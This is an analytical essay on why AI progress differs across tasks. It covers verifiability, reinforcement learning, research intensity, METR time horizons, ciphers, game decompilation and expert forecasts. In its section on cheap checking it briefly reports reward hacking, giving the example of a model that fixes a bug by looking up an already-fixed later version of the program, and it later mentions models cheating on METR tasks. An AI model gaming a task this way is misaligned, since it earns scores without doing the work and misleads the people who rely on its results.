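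Excluding driving, doubling times still range from two to six months. At those rates, horizons would grow by a factor of 64 or 4 in a year. Some of that range is measurement error. For several benchmarks, METR had only one overall score per model, so it couldn't estimate β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. It assumed β was 0.6, the average on its own tasks. Suppose a model's success rate on one-hour tasks rises from 50% to 75%, a gain of 1.10 in log-odds. If β is 0.6 for each doubling of task length, the horizon has doubled 1.8 times. If β is really 1.2, it has doubled only 0.9 times, and assuming 0.6 would make progress look twice as fast as it was.

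Some of the human times are also rough estimates. One of METR's researchers timed himself on 28 problems from the MATH benchmark and got 24 right. For LiveCodeBench, he assumed that easy, medium and hard programming problems take 8, 20 and 40 minutes, based on his memory of practising for job interviews. METR says each benchmark's result is fairly noisy, but it finds no domain where progress was clearly slower than exponential.

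A bigger limitation is the choice of tasks. METR notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train for. The benchmarks mostly leave out the skills needed for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. The comparison therefore shows how pace varies among tasks that are fairly easy to check, but not whether hard-to-check tasks improve more slowly.

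No newer comparison covers as many domains. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still relied on the 2025 results in May 2026. Software horizons have grown to about a working week since 2025, so the levels from that year are far out of date, and the gaps between domains may have changed too. METR adds that AI agents do much worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it with automatic tests.

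### A speed-up on tasks that are easy to check

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons for software, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and results on WeirdML V2. In WeirdML V2, models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems.

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. A flexible curve can always be made to fit past data, so the researchers fitted each curve to the early data only and checked how well it predicted the next six months. They then added one more observation and repeated the test.

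On the first three measures, two straight lines gave the best predictions, one for reasoning models and one for the others. Reasoning models, which companies began to release in 2024, write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. They brought a one-off jump in performance, followed by progress two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

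The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. WeirdML is easy to check because a program can measure the accuracy of each submission, so this result suggests that easy checking alone isn't enough to speed up progress.

Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML differs from what companies train for. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, whereas recent training has focused on agents that can run and correct their programs many times. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a real acceleration would have been hard to detect.

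Epoch AI also warns against assuming that progress has sped up everywhere. The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics, which companies have deliberately tried to improve and which computers can check automatically. Progress may have sped up less on tasks that are harder to check, but none of the four measures tests such tasks separately.

### How cheap checking becomes progress

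Verifiability matters so much because companies now train models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the successful approaches more likely. The grader may be a program, such as a set of software tests, or another language model with a list of criteria.

Suppose a model attempts a programming problem eight times and two attempts pass the tests. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average score is 0.25. In a simple version of the method, each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below it. Training then makes the steps in the successes more likely and those in the failures less likely. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, none differs from the average, so the model learns nothing from them.

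A model can therefore learn only from tasks it sometimes gets right. Barber and Denain collected the views of 18 people at AI companies and at the start-ups that build training tasks for them. Several wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. The chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 73% when the success rate is 2%, but only 6% when it is 0.1%. One interviewee described mixing tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because the tasks the model always fails at first can become learnable as it improves on the others.

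This threshold could turn small differences between tasks into large differences in how fast they improve. If a model succeeds at one task 3% of the time and at another 0.1% of the time, training can start to improve the first long before the second, even though the model is bad at both. The second may improve abruptly once the model's general abilities are good enough for training to work on it.

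The method also requires grading many attempts. Training once on 10,000 tasks with 64 attempts each produces 640,000 to grade. A program can check them for very little money. If an expert paid $100 an hour spent 15 minutes on each one, the grading would cost $16 million, and the company would have to pay again for the next round.

A check that is easy to run is useful only if it is hard to cheat. Barber and Denain's interviewees cited reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task, as a top concern. In one example, a model asked to fix a bug looks up a later version of the program in which the developers had already fixed it. Unit tests, which check whether parts of a program behave correctly, also miss some of what engineers care about, such as whether the code will be easy to change later.

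When checking a model's work is expensive, companies can pay experts to write a list of criteria for a language model to apply, or they can train a model to imitate good examples, which requires no grader during training. An interviewee said imitation is more practical when good examples are easy to produce but reliable grading is difficult. How easy a task is to check therefore depends partly on how much companies spend on it, and tasks in which they see enough commercial value may become easier to check.

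OpenAI's models give some evidence of how much this later stage of training can achieve. According to SemiAnalysis, an analyst newsletter, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months its progress came from later training. During that period, growth in pretraining couldn't have made some skills improve faster than others. But these models also reasoned for longer before answering, and some tasks may gain more from that than others.

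Having an easy way to check results helps after training too. An agent that can test its own work can find and correct mistakes, then try again without human help. Given enough compute, it may eventually succeed at a task that it usually fails on the first attempt. But letting it work for days is worthwhile only if there is a way to tell when it has succeeded, so the same model may be given much more compute for one task than for another.

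### A test that found almost nothing

If easy checking or familiar training material explains what AI is good at, the effect might appear among METR's software tasks, and in 2026 a researcher looked for it there. One hypothesis, from Ryan Greenblatt, was that agents do best on software tasks that are easy to check and require few new ideas.

The researcher had GPT-5.4 explore each task's environment and judge about 25 properties, nearly all with a yes or no. These included whether an agent could check its score easily and without limit, whether the task resembled those that companies train on, and whether an agent could solve it by combining known approaches or would have to invent one. The study covered METR's two sets of longer tasks and left out the shortest tasks, which recent models solve easily.

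The researcher then measured whether each task was easier or harder for AI than its length predicted. If a model with a four-hour time horizon succeeds at a four-hour task 80% of the time instead of 50%, the task is 30 percentage points easier than predicted. The researcher averaged these differences over four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and compared tasks that had each property with tasks that lacked it.

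The three properties that the researcher had named in advance as the most promising had small effects, one of them opposite to the prediction. Only one of the other properties had a significant effect in the predicted direction. Tasks that an agent could solve with known approaches were easier than expected, but this result barely reached significance, and on only one of three statistical measures.

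The author doesn't regard this as disproof, because all the tasks in the study were software tasks that a computer could grade, so they differed little in verifiability. A study of professional basketball players might likewise find that height hardly predicts who scores most, although height matters a lot in becoming a professional. The yes-or-no judgements were also crude, and GPT-5.4 didn't see the correct solutions, which might have helped it judge how much original thinking a task needed.

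The measure of difficulty has errors. If METR's human testers were unusually slow at a task, that task will look surprisingly easy for AI. Models that cheated got a score of zero, even if they could have solved the task honestly. The author also suspects that several properties matter and affect one another, so testing one property at a time could miss their effects. The author's best guess is still that models do best on tasks close to their training material and on tasks where they can improve a solution in small steps.

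The study also tested which tasks were easier for recent models, not which had improved faster. A task that had always been easy for AI would look the same as one at which AI had recently improved a lot. To measure the speed of improvement, someone would have to calculate the same differences for several generations of models and see how they changed for each task.

The result is still a problem for predicting progress from a short description of a task. METR was similarly surprised to find that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price a client paid for a job didn't significantly predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. Verifiability may explain the large gap between mathematics and nursing but little of the variation among software tasks.

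### What companies pay to train

Research intensity used to mean how many people worked on a task. For a general-purpose model, the closest equivalent is how much of the model's training a company devotes to the task. This research may not appear in published papers, but someone still has to choose the training tasks, write them and build the graders.

The people Barber and Denain interviewed said demand was first for mathematics and programming, starting with o1, and then grew for office work, such as filing expense reports, making spreadsheets and updating customer records. Demand for mathematics may now be shrinking, partly because training on it improves other skills less. One founder said AI companies focus on "what's valuable and what is quantifiable", which would make both commercial value and verifiability causes of research intensity.

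This order roughly matches the early gains in performance. Programming and mathematics received attention first, and those are the areas where Epoch AI found that progress accelerated. OpenAI says it gave GPT-6 Astra targeted training for professional work, and Astra's score on business workflows more than doubled. But its score on OpenAI's own design tasks, which the company also counts as professional work, rose by less than three points. OpenAI doesn't disclose how much training each kind of work received.

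Estimates of total spending on training environments differ widely. An environment is the setting in which a model attempts a task, such as a copy of a website or a folder of computer code. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year. It expected AI companies' spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026, but even a fivefold increase from $50 million would bring the total to only $250 million.

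The two figures may measure different things. Wing VC, an investment firm, based its estimate on companies that sell programming and computer-use environments. Anthropic also builds some environments itself, and the $1 billion was discussed but may not have been spent.

The difference between $1 billion and $50 million affects how plausible the spending explanation is. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, according to figures from The Information that Epoch AI compiled. A billion dollars would be about a quarter of that, and $50 million about 1%. At the usual price of $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks, and $50 million would buy 25,000 to 250,000.

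Spending on environments also understates the effort that goes into improving a skill, because running the training costs more than the environments do. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that companies spend around $2,400 on compute for each training task, more than most tasks cost to create. A company that buys twice as many programming tasks will therefore probably also devote more compute to programming. Skills trained into the same model thus receive different shares of its total training compute.

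Even if these figures were available for each task, a strong correlation between training spending and progress could arise partly because companies are good at recognising which tasks are about to improve. They avoid training models on tasks where the models never succeed, so money goes to tasks that are already within reach. The same problem arises when researchers crowd into successful fields.

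An AI company could separate cause from effect by randomly dividing similar tasks into two groups, training a model on one group and testing it on both. Improvement on the trained group alone would show the effect of targeted training, while improvement on both would suggest that the skill spreads. AI companies are well placed to run such experiments but have strong commercial reasons not to publish which skills they are training.

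### Historical ciphers

AI also improves quickly at tasks that companies have little obvious reason to target. In September 2026, amateurs began using general-purpose models to solve historical ciphers that had gone unsolved for decades or centuries. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) describes how Carter Church, an AI engineer, used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Church needed to know very little about codebreaking or the period. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who maintains an online list of unsolved ciphers and verified the solution, said AI had cracked most of them since mid-September.

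Researchers were already developing specialized AI models to break ciphers, but the burst of solutions came after companies released stronger general-purpose models. That counts against the narrow research-intensity explanation that AI improves at a task because people work on that task.

Schneier (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message*, quotes an account of how Astra, a general model, broke a German army message that had remained unsolved since 1941. A user asked it only to see whether it could break any of the unsolved messages on a website. Astra chose the most promising one and suspected that a related message contained some of the same text. It guessed that a place name, Rosenow, appeared twice in a row, then wrote its own Enigma simulator and a program to search for a key that fitted the guess.

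Little of this is special to historical ciphers. Programming is among the skills that companies train most heavily, and they also train models to search for information. According to *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (Breen, 2026), the key step was noticing what information was available, including a recent note about related messages in a German archive. Codebreaking has had some attention too, since people test AI models in hacking contests, where cryptography puzzles are standard. GPT-5 had already outperformed 93% of the human competitors in one of the hardest contests of 2025.

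Cipher solutions are also very easy to check, because a wrong key produces gibberish. If each letter of an English message stands for another letter, there are about 4 × 10^26 possible keys, but about 30 letters of text are usually enough to rule out all but one readable solution. Historical ciphers can be much more complicated, but an agent can still recognise success without knowing the answer in advance. Tomokiyo expects some of the remaining ciphers to stay unsolved for years because AI has less relevant data to work with.

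Breen, a historian, thinks an important reason AI has advanced so much faster in mathematics than in the humanities is that mathematical results can be clearly proved. In his own experiment with a supposedly coded book by John Dee, an Elizabethan occultist, by contrast, Astra concluded that the book isn't in code and consists almost entirely of nonsense syllables. Breen finds this plausible, but there is no decoded message that anyone could read to confirm it.

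### The source code of games

Hobbyists saw a similar burst of progress in matching decompilation. Developers write a game in a programming language and then compile it into instructions for a computer. Hobbyists try to recover code that compiles into the same file, byte for byte. The administrator of decomp.dev, a website that tracked such projects, said any moderately large game used to take a group of volunteers years. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the site closed in October 2026 because AI had made the work so much easier that it broke the community.

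*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) recounts a three-month project to rebuild a popular shooting game with AI agents and several human collaborators. According to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*, the game was *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* (2009), and 83% of the rebuilt game's functions now match the original exactly. A token is a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes.

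TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* attributes much of the recent success to being able to check for an exact match. An agent can compile its code, compare the result with the original and try again for hours without anyone grading it. This is the second way verifiability helps, by making it worthwhile to use a lot of compute on one task after training.

But decompilation was much less neglected than it first appears. It is a form of reverse engineering, which security researchers use to find out what suspicious programs do. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026) lists reverse engineering of compiled programs among the new capabilities of a model that OpenAI adapted for security work in April 2026. SRE-Bench, on which GPT-6 Astra did so much better than its predecessor, tests the same skill, and Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026) lists games as one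 of the benchmark's five domains.

SRE-Bench tests whether an agent understands a program, not whether it can rebuild one. ProgramBench comes closer. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) describes how agents in ProgramBench receive a compiled program and its documentation and must write a new program that behaves the same way. None of this shows that OpenAI trained its models on games, but the company was clearly working on closely related skills.

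Human effort on the task also mattered. TechSpot reports that many of the newly completed games built on five or six years of volunteer work, and that AI mostly completed the final stage, where such projects had usually stalled. Volunteers had also built the tools that agents use to compare their code with the original. Codebreakers had likewise collected unsolved ciphers and put them online. Research intensity may therefore have contributed to both bursts of progress, though most of this work happened outside AI companies and before the new models existed.

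Ciphers and game code show that AI can improve quickly at a task that isn't an AI company's known target, at least if the task draws on skills that companies do train and has a reliable check. They can't show that a reliable check is necessary, because people tend to notice the successes they can confirm. If the same models had improved just as much at judging a historian's argument, the improvement might have been missed, because nobody could have confirmed it by comparing two files byte for byte.

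## Can the explanations be told apart, and do they help to forecast?

The possible causes of fast progress influence one another. When a method starts to work on a task, researchers move to that task, as they did to ImageNet after 2012. They bring money for computers, which raises scores further, and build new benchmarks, which attract more work. In *AI benchmarks should be like unit tests*, the software entrepreneur Konwinski (2024) argues that a good benchmark tests something today's models fail at, because the failure shows researchers and engineers where improvement matters most. Once models pass the benchmark, someone builds a harder one.

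A task that has been popular for several years has more researchers, more compute and better benchmarks than a neglected one, and researchers usually applied deep learning to it earlier. Comparing the two can't show which of these advantages made AI improve faster at the popular one.

Researchers can seem to cause progress when they have no effect on it. Suppose errors fall by 10% a year on one task, 20% on another and 40% on a third, however many people work on them. Each task starts with 100 researchers, and that number grows each year by the same percentage as the task's errors fell. After five years the tasks have 161, 249 and 538 researchers, and the correlation between the number of researchers and the pace of progress is 0.99.

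Checking whether the researchers came before the progress wouldn't reveal the mistake. The task with the most researchers in year four also improves fastest in year five, because it improves fastest every year. Only data from the first year can reveal the mistake, because the tasks have equal numbers of researchers that year but already improve at different speeds.

### Trends that rise together

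A regression can separate two causes only if they sometimes move independently. Erdil and colleagues give a rule of thumb for how much the data are worth when they don't:

effective observations = n × (1 − ρ²)

Here n is the number of observations and ρ is the correlation between the two causes. One cause predicts a share ρ² of the variation in the other, so only the remaining share, 1 − ρ², is useful for estimating each cause's separate effect.

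In the US productivity data described earlier, the two quantities were the number of researchers and the level of productivity already reached, which affects how hard further progress is. Their correlation was 0.974, so 67 years of data shrink to 67 × (1 − 0.949), or about 3.4 observations. The loss is small for moderate correlations and severe for high ones:

| Correlation between the causes | Effective observations out of 67 |
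|---|---|
| 0 | 67 |
| 0.5 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 13 |
| 0.974 | 3.4 |
| 0.99 | 1.3 |

The estimates were correspondingly imprecise. Erdil and colleagues put λ, the effect of extra research, at 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, and β, the rate at which progress gets harder, at 5.42 with a standard error of 2.51. When they repeated the analysis on 100 resampled versions of the data, six gave a negative λ, which would mean that more research slows progress.

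The same arithmetic applies to researchers and compute on an AI task, where the records are much shorter. If a benchmark has ten yearly records and the two causes have a correlation of 0.95, the ten records give about as much information about each cause's separate effect as one record would if the causes were uncorrelated.

High correlation affects the estimate of the ratio λ/β, the returns to research effort, much less. Excluding negative values of λ, Erdil and colleagues estimated the ratio at 0.25, with a standard error of only 0.06. The data can therefore show fairly well how fast productivity grows when research grows at a given rate, provided that research has any effect.

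So a forecaster doesn't always need to separate the causes. Suppose the log-odds of success on a task rise by 0.6 a year. Under one theory, compute contributes 0.5 of this and researchers contribute 0.1, while a rival theory reverses the two numbers. The theories give the same forecast as long as compute and the number of researchers keep growing as before. If compute stops growing, the first theory implies a gain of 0.1 a year and the second implies 0.5. Separating the causes matters most when a trend breaks, and the smooth trends of the past contain the least information about that case.

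### Three tasks that would separate the explanations

The explanations disagree more clearly about tasks that are popular in one respect and neglected in another. Consider three invented examples, all of which the same general-purpose model attempts:

- Recognising common animals in photographs, a popular task whose benchmark is near its ceiling.
- Filling crossword grids of unusual shapes, a neglected task that is easy to check, because a program can look up every word in a dictionary.
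- Planning exhibitions for small museums, a neglected task that is hard to check, because experts disagree about what makes a good one.

Suppose that deep learning overtook older methods on the photographs in 2012 and on the other two tasks in 2023.

| Explanation | Animal photographs | Crossword grids | Museum exhibitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research intensity | Fast | Slow | Slow |
| Saturation | Flat scores, whatever the real pace | Scores follow the real pace | Scores follow the real pace, if a benchmark exists |
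| Compute | Improves with larger models | Improves with larger models and longer attempts | Improves with larger models |
| Onset year | Slow | Fast | Fast |
| Verifiability | Fast | Fast | Slow |

Crosswords and exhibitions are the most useful pair to compare. Both have few researchers and the same onset year, so if AI improves much faster at crosswords, neither the number of researchers nor the onset year can be the reason. Verifiability would be the obvious candidate. It could help during training, or it could let an agent keep trying until its grid passes the check, in which case extra compute would also explain part of the difference.

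Flat scores on the photographs are consistent with both saturation and an early onset year. Scores on a harder set of photographs would help to distinguish between the two.

Historical ciphers and game code resemble the crossword task, but people noticed those tasks because AI had succeeded at them. A fair test would choose the neglected tasks before anyone knew the results. It would also have to define "neglected" carefully, since a model may solve crosswords by writing a program, and programming gets a lot of research attention.

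### Studies that could separate them

Real tasks differ in many more ways than these three, so a convincing study would need to follow hundreds of them for several years. It could fit an equation of this kind:

progress on task i in year t = aᵢ + bₜ + c × ln(researchers on task i in year t − 1)

The number aᵢ captures whatever makes a task permanently easy or hard for AI, and bₜ captures whatever affects every task in the same year, such as cheaper chips. With both accounted for, c measures whether a task improves faster than usual after it gains researchers. In the earlier example, where researchers had no effect, c would correctly be zero, because each task's pace stayed the same as its workforce grew.

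Such a study would need about 190 independent observations to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.2. If the number of researchers also has a correlation of 0.8 with compute, the requirement rises to about 540 under Erdil and colleagues' formula. Even with that much data, the equation would give the wrong answer if researchers join a task because they can tell a breakthrough is near.

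A sudden outside change can reduce that problem. Suppose errors have been falling by 10% a year on 60 similar tasks, and a funder then doubles its grants for 30 of them. Afterwards, errors fall by 18% a year on those 30 tasks and by 14% on the others. The increase of 4 percentage points on the others probably comes from something that helped every task, perhaps a better general-purpose model. The grants would then account for the remaining 4 points of the increase on the 30 tasks.

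This reasoning works only if the funder didn't pick the most promising tasks. The comparison also understates what the grants achieved if the funded research helped the other 30 tasks.

A change in method can serve the same purpose when it reaches only some tasks. The number of researchers barely changes in the first few months, so an immediate jump must come mostly from the method. Stockfish's adoption of a neural network was such a change, but it affected only one program. A similar change across dozens of tasks would show whether progress usually returns to its old pace afterwards, as it did in Stockfish, or stays faster until new researchers arrive.

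To separate the effect of verifiability from that of targeted training, researchers could test skills before anyone trains models for them. They could write tests of 40 new skills, 20 that a program can grade and 20 that need expert judges. For two years they would keep the tests secret and run every major new model on them. Then they would publish a random half of the tests of each kind, with practice problems, and keep testing new models on all 40 skills for another two years.

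If progress speeds up mainly on the published tests, targeted training has a large effect. If skills that a program can grade improve faster even while their tests are secret, companies can't be training on those tests, but training on similar skills may be helping. If neither happens, the cause is probably something else, such as how much relevant text the models were trained on.

Secrecy would be hard to maintain, because testing a closed model usually means sending the questions to the company that runs it. Companies might also ignore the published tests. The effect of training would then remain unknown, but comparing the two kinds of skill would still be useful.

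### Forecasts for particular tasks

If AI researchers understood why some tasks improve faster than others, their forecasts should at least put the tasks in roughly the right order. Katja Grace and colleagues first surveyed researchers for such forecasts in 2016 and published the results in 2017 as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* The table lists six of the tasks and the year by which respondents thought AI had an even chance of managing each.

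| Task | Forecast in 2016 | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beating the best StarCraft players from a video of the screen | 2022 | AlphaStar beat professionals in 2018, but with more direct access to the game |
| Folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Robots were still failing at most household tasks in early 2026 |
| Translating as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | Language models could do this for most major languages by about 2023 |
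| Writing a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | Language models could do this by about 2023 |
| Writing a bestselling novel or story | 2049 | No clear result |
| Proving publishable theorems in mathematics | 2059 | Decades ahead of the forecast |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the latest survey with published results, which dates from October 2023. The survey drew 2,778 respondents and covered 39 tasks, with about 250 estimates for each. The respondents thought 33 of the tasks had at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years.

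Respondents were again strikingly wrong about mathematics. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. That puts the mathematics in about 2043 at the earliest. Yet by 2026, one of OpenAI's models was producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The survey's wording requires AI to work without human input, so whether the model met the exact milestone depends on how much people contributed. But their contribution could hardly account for an error of 17 years or more.

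Verifiability doesn't fully explain the forecasting errors. Researchers badly underestimated progress in mathematics, where proofs can be checked, but they overestimated progress in robotics, even though it is easy to see whether a shirt is folded. The obstacle for robots is more likely that each attempt takes time and wears out equipment, so they can't practise as easily as a model can practise mathematics. AI could also write the essays earlier than researchers had expected, although essays are hard to grade objectively. Language models learned to write mainly by predicting text, which requires no grader.

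Attention and compute fit the mathematics forecasts just as well as verifiability does. AI companies trained their models heavily on mathematics, and reasoning models use a lot of compute on each problem. All three causes favour mathematics, so six tasks aren't enough to tell them apart. The table also can't show an error in the forecast for the novel, because nobody can readily confirm whether an AI's story is good enough to be a bestseller. Large errors are easier to find on tasks that are easy to check, so errors would correlate with verifiability even if verifiability had no effect on progress.

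The survey's definition of success creates a similar bias for attention. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced AI companies could do it within a year, whether or not any company chooses to. But the public sees only what companies do, so if a forecast was right and no company tried the task, the forecast will look too early. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine-learning researchers, avoided this by asking when milestones would be "achieved and made public". Its forecasts are therefore easier to score, but they depend partly on guesses about what companies will choose to work on.

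Forecasts from different years also can't simply be compared. Fifteen of 18 tasks from the 2016 survey had later predicted dates in the newer surveys, although AI had improved enormously in between. This may be partly because of the method. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve for each respondent that covers only future dates, so the results couldn't show that AI had already mastered a task. They also kept old tasks in the survey whether or not they thought AI had achieved them.

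Small changes in wording also affected the forecasts. Some respondents gave the year in which a milestone would reach a given probability, while others gave the probability for a given year. Machines had an even chance of outperforming people at every task within 17 years under the first wording and 34 years under the second. An error of a factor of two in a forecast may therefore come more from the wording of the question than from any belief about what drives progress.

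Later forecasts for programming were also too cautious. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from one three-month period. The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower. But the experts forecast a gain of only about 0.28 a year in log-odds, less than the record score on SWE-Bench Pro rose in an average month.

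Forecasts for a single year have done better. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a survey of forecasts for 2025 by the website AI Digest. On average, forecasters were about right on benchmark scores, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. The results are therefore good evidence that people can extend recent trends on closely watched benchmarks by a year, but little evidence about neglected tasks or what happens when a trend breaks. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the survey also helps to track whether automating AI research is leading to a surge in capabilities.

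### Abilities without benchmarks

Some critics think that forecasts based on benchmarks are too optimistic about abilities that benchmarks don't measure. They argue that people build benchmarks for abilities that are easy to measure, and that these are also easy to train for, because developers can see quickly whether a change helped. Training then improves these abilities, and others like them, faster than abilities that nobody can score.

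The error can be large when a job requires both abilities that have benchmarks and abilities that don't. Suppose a project requires ten abilities, and AI must succeed at all ten to complete it. At first it has a 50% chance on each, independently of the others, so it completes the project 0.1% of the time. Two years later, it has a 90% chance on the four abilities with benchmarks and a 60% chance on the other six. Someone who assumed that all ten had improved like the first four would expect it to complete the project 35% of the time, but it would actually do so 3% of the time.

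The forum post *The “Length” of “Horizons”* applies this kind of criticism to METR's time horizons. The tasks used to measure them all have precise instructions and automatic checks, as benchmark tasks typically do, and the post argues that none requires a new idea.

Keeping a benchmark's questions secret stops companies from training on those exact questions, so the score no longer exaggerates a model's ability on similar ones. But if training has made models good at exam questions in general, the score will still be a poor guide to work that looks nothing like an exam.

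Benchmark makers can reply that they keep extending what they measure. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* discusses the recent benchmarks MirrorCode, a set of long programming tasks, and FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of unsolved mathematics problems. Both are much closer to real work than multiple-choice questions are, but they mainly add harder tests of programming and mathematics, which benchmarks already measured.

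Another reply is that AI companies may be right to start with what they can measure. If models take over the programming in AI research, researchers can run more experiments, including some on skills that are hard to score. This would help less if the main limits on research are compute and good judgement about which experiments to run. There is no good benchmark for that judgement either.

Some forecasters accept the criticism and try to adjust their forecasts. They estimate when models will master a benchmark, list the ways real work differs from it, such as larger programs or slower feedback, and add time for each difference. That is better than ignoring the differences, but the added time is mostly guesswork wherever nobody has measured how fast AI is improving.

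Evidence since the argument became common supports both sides. In early 2025, people often complained that models could beat most programmers in a contest but couldn't do a programmer's job unsupervised for even an hour. Models have since learned to complete software tasks that take people a week, so at least one missing ability, working alone for long periods, improved quickly. But agents still do much worse when METR judges their work as a whole, and GPT-6 Astra was barely better than its predecessor at medicine and design. It also scored barely higher on one software benchmark, so verifiability can't be the whole explanation.

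More direct evidence would be affordable, because measuring a skill takes far less grading than training a model on it. The training example in the previous section needed 640,000 graded attempts. If five generations of models each wrote 100 museum exhibition plans, and three experts graded every plan, that would take only 1,500 grades. At 15 minutes per grade and $100 an hour, the grading would cost $37,500, or about $1.1 million for 30 tasks of this kind.

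The results would show whether hard-to-check tasks are improving more slowly or are only behind, which makes a large difference to forecasts. Suppose the time horizon for programming doubles every four months, and the horizon for planning exhibitions is now six doublings shorter. If the exhibition horizon doubles at the same rate, it will reach today's programming level in two years. If it takes twice as long to double, it will need four years, and the gap between the two will have grown from six doublings to 12.
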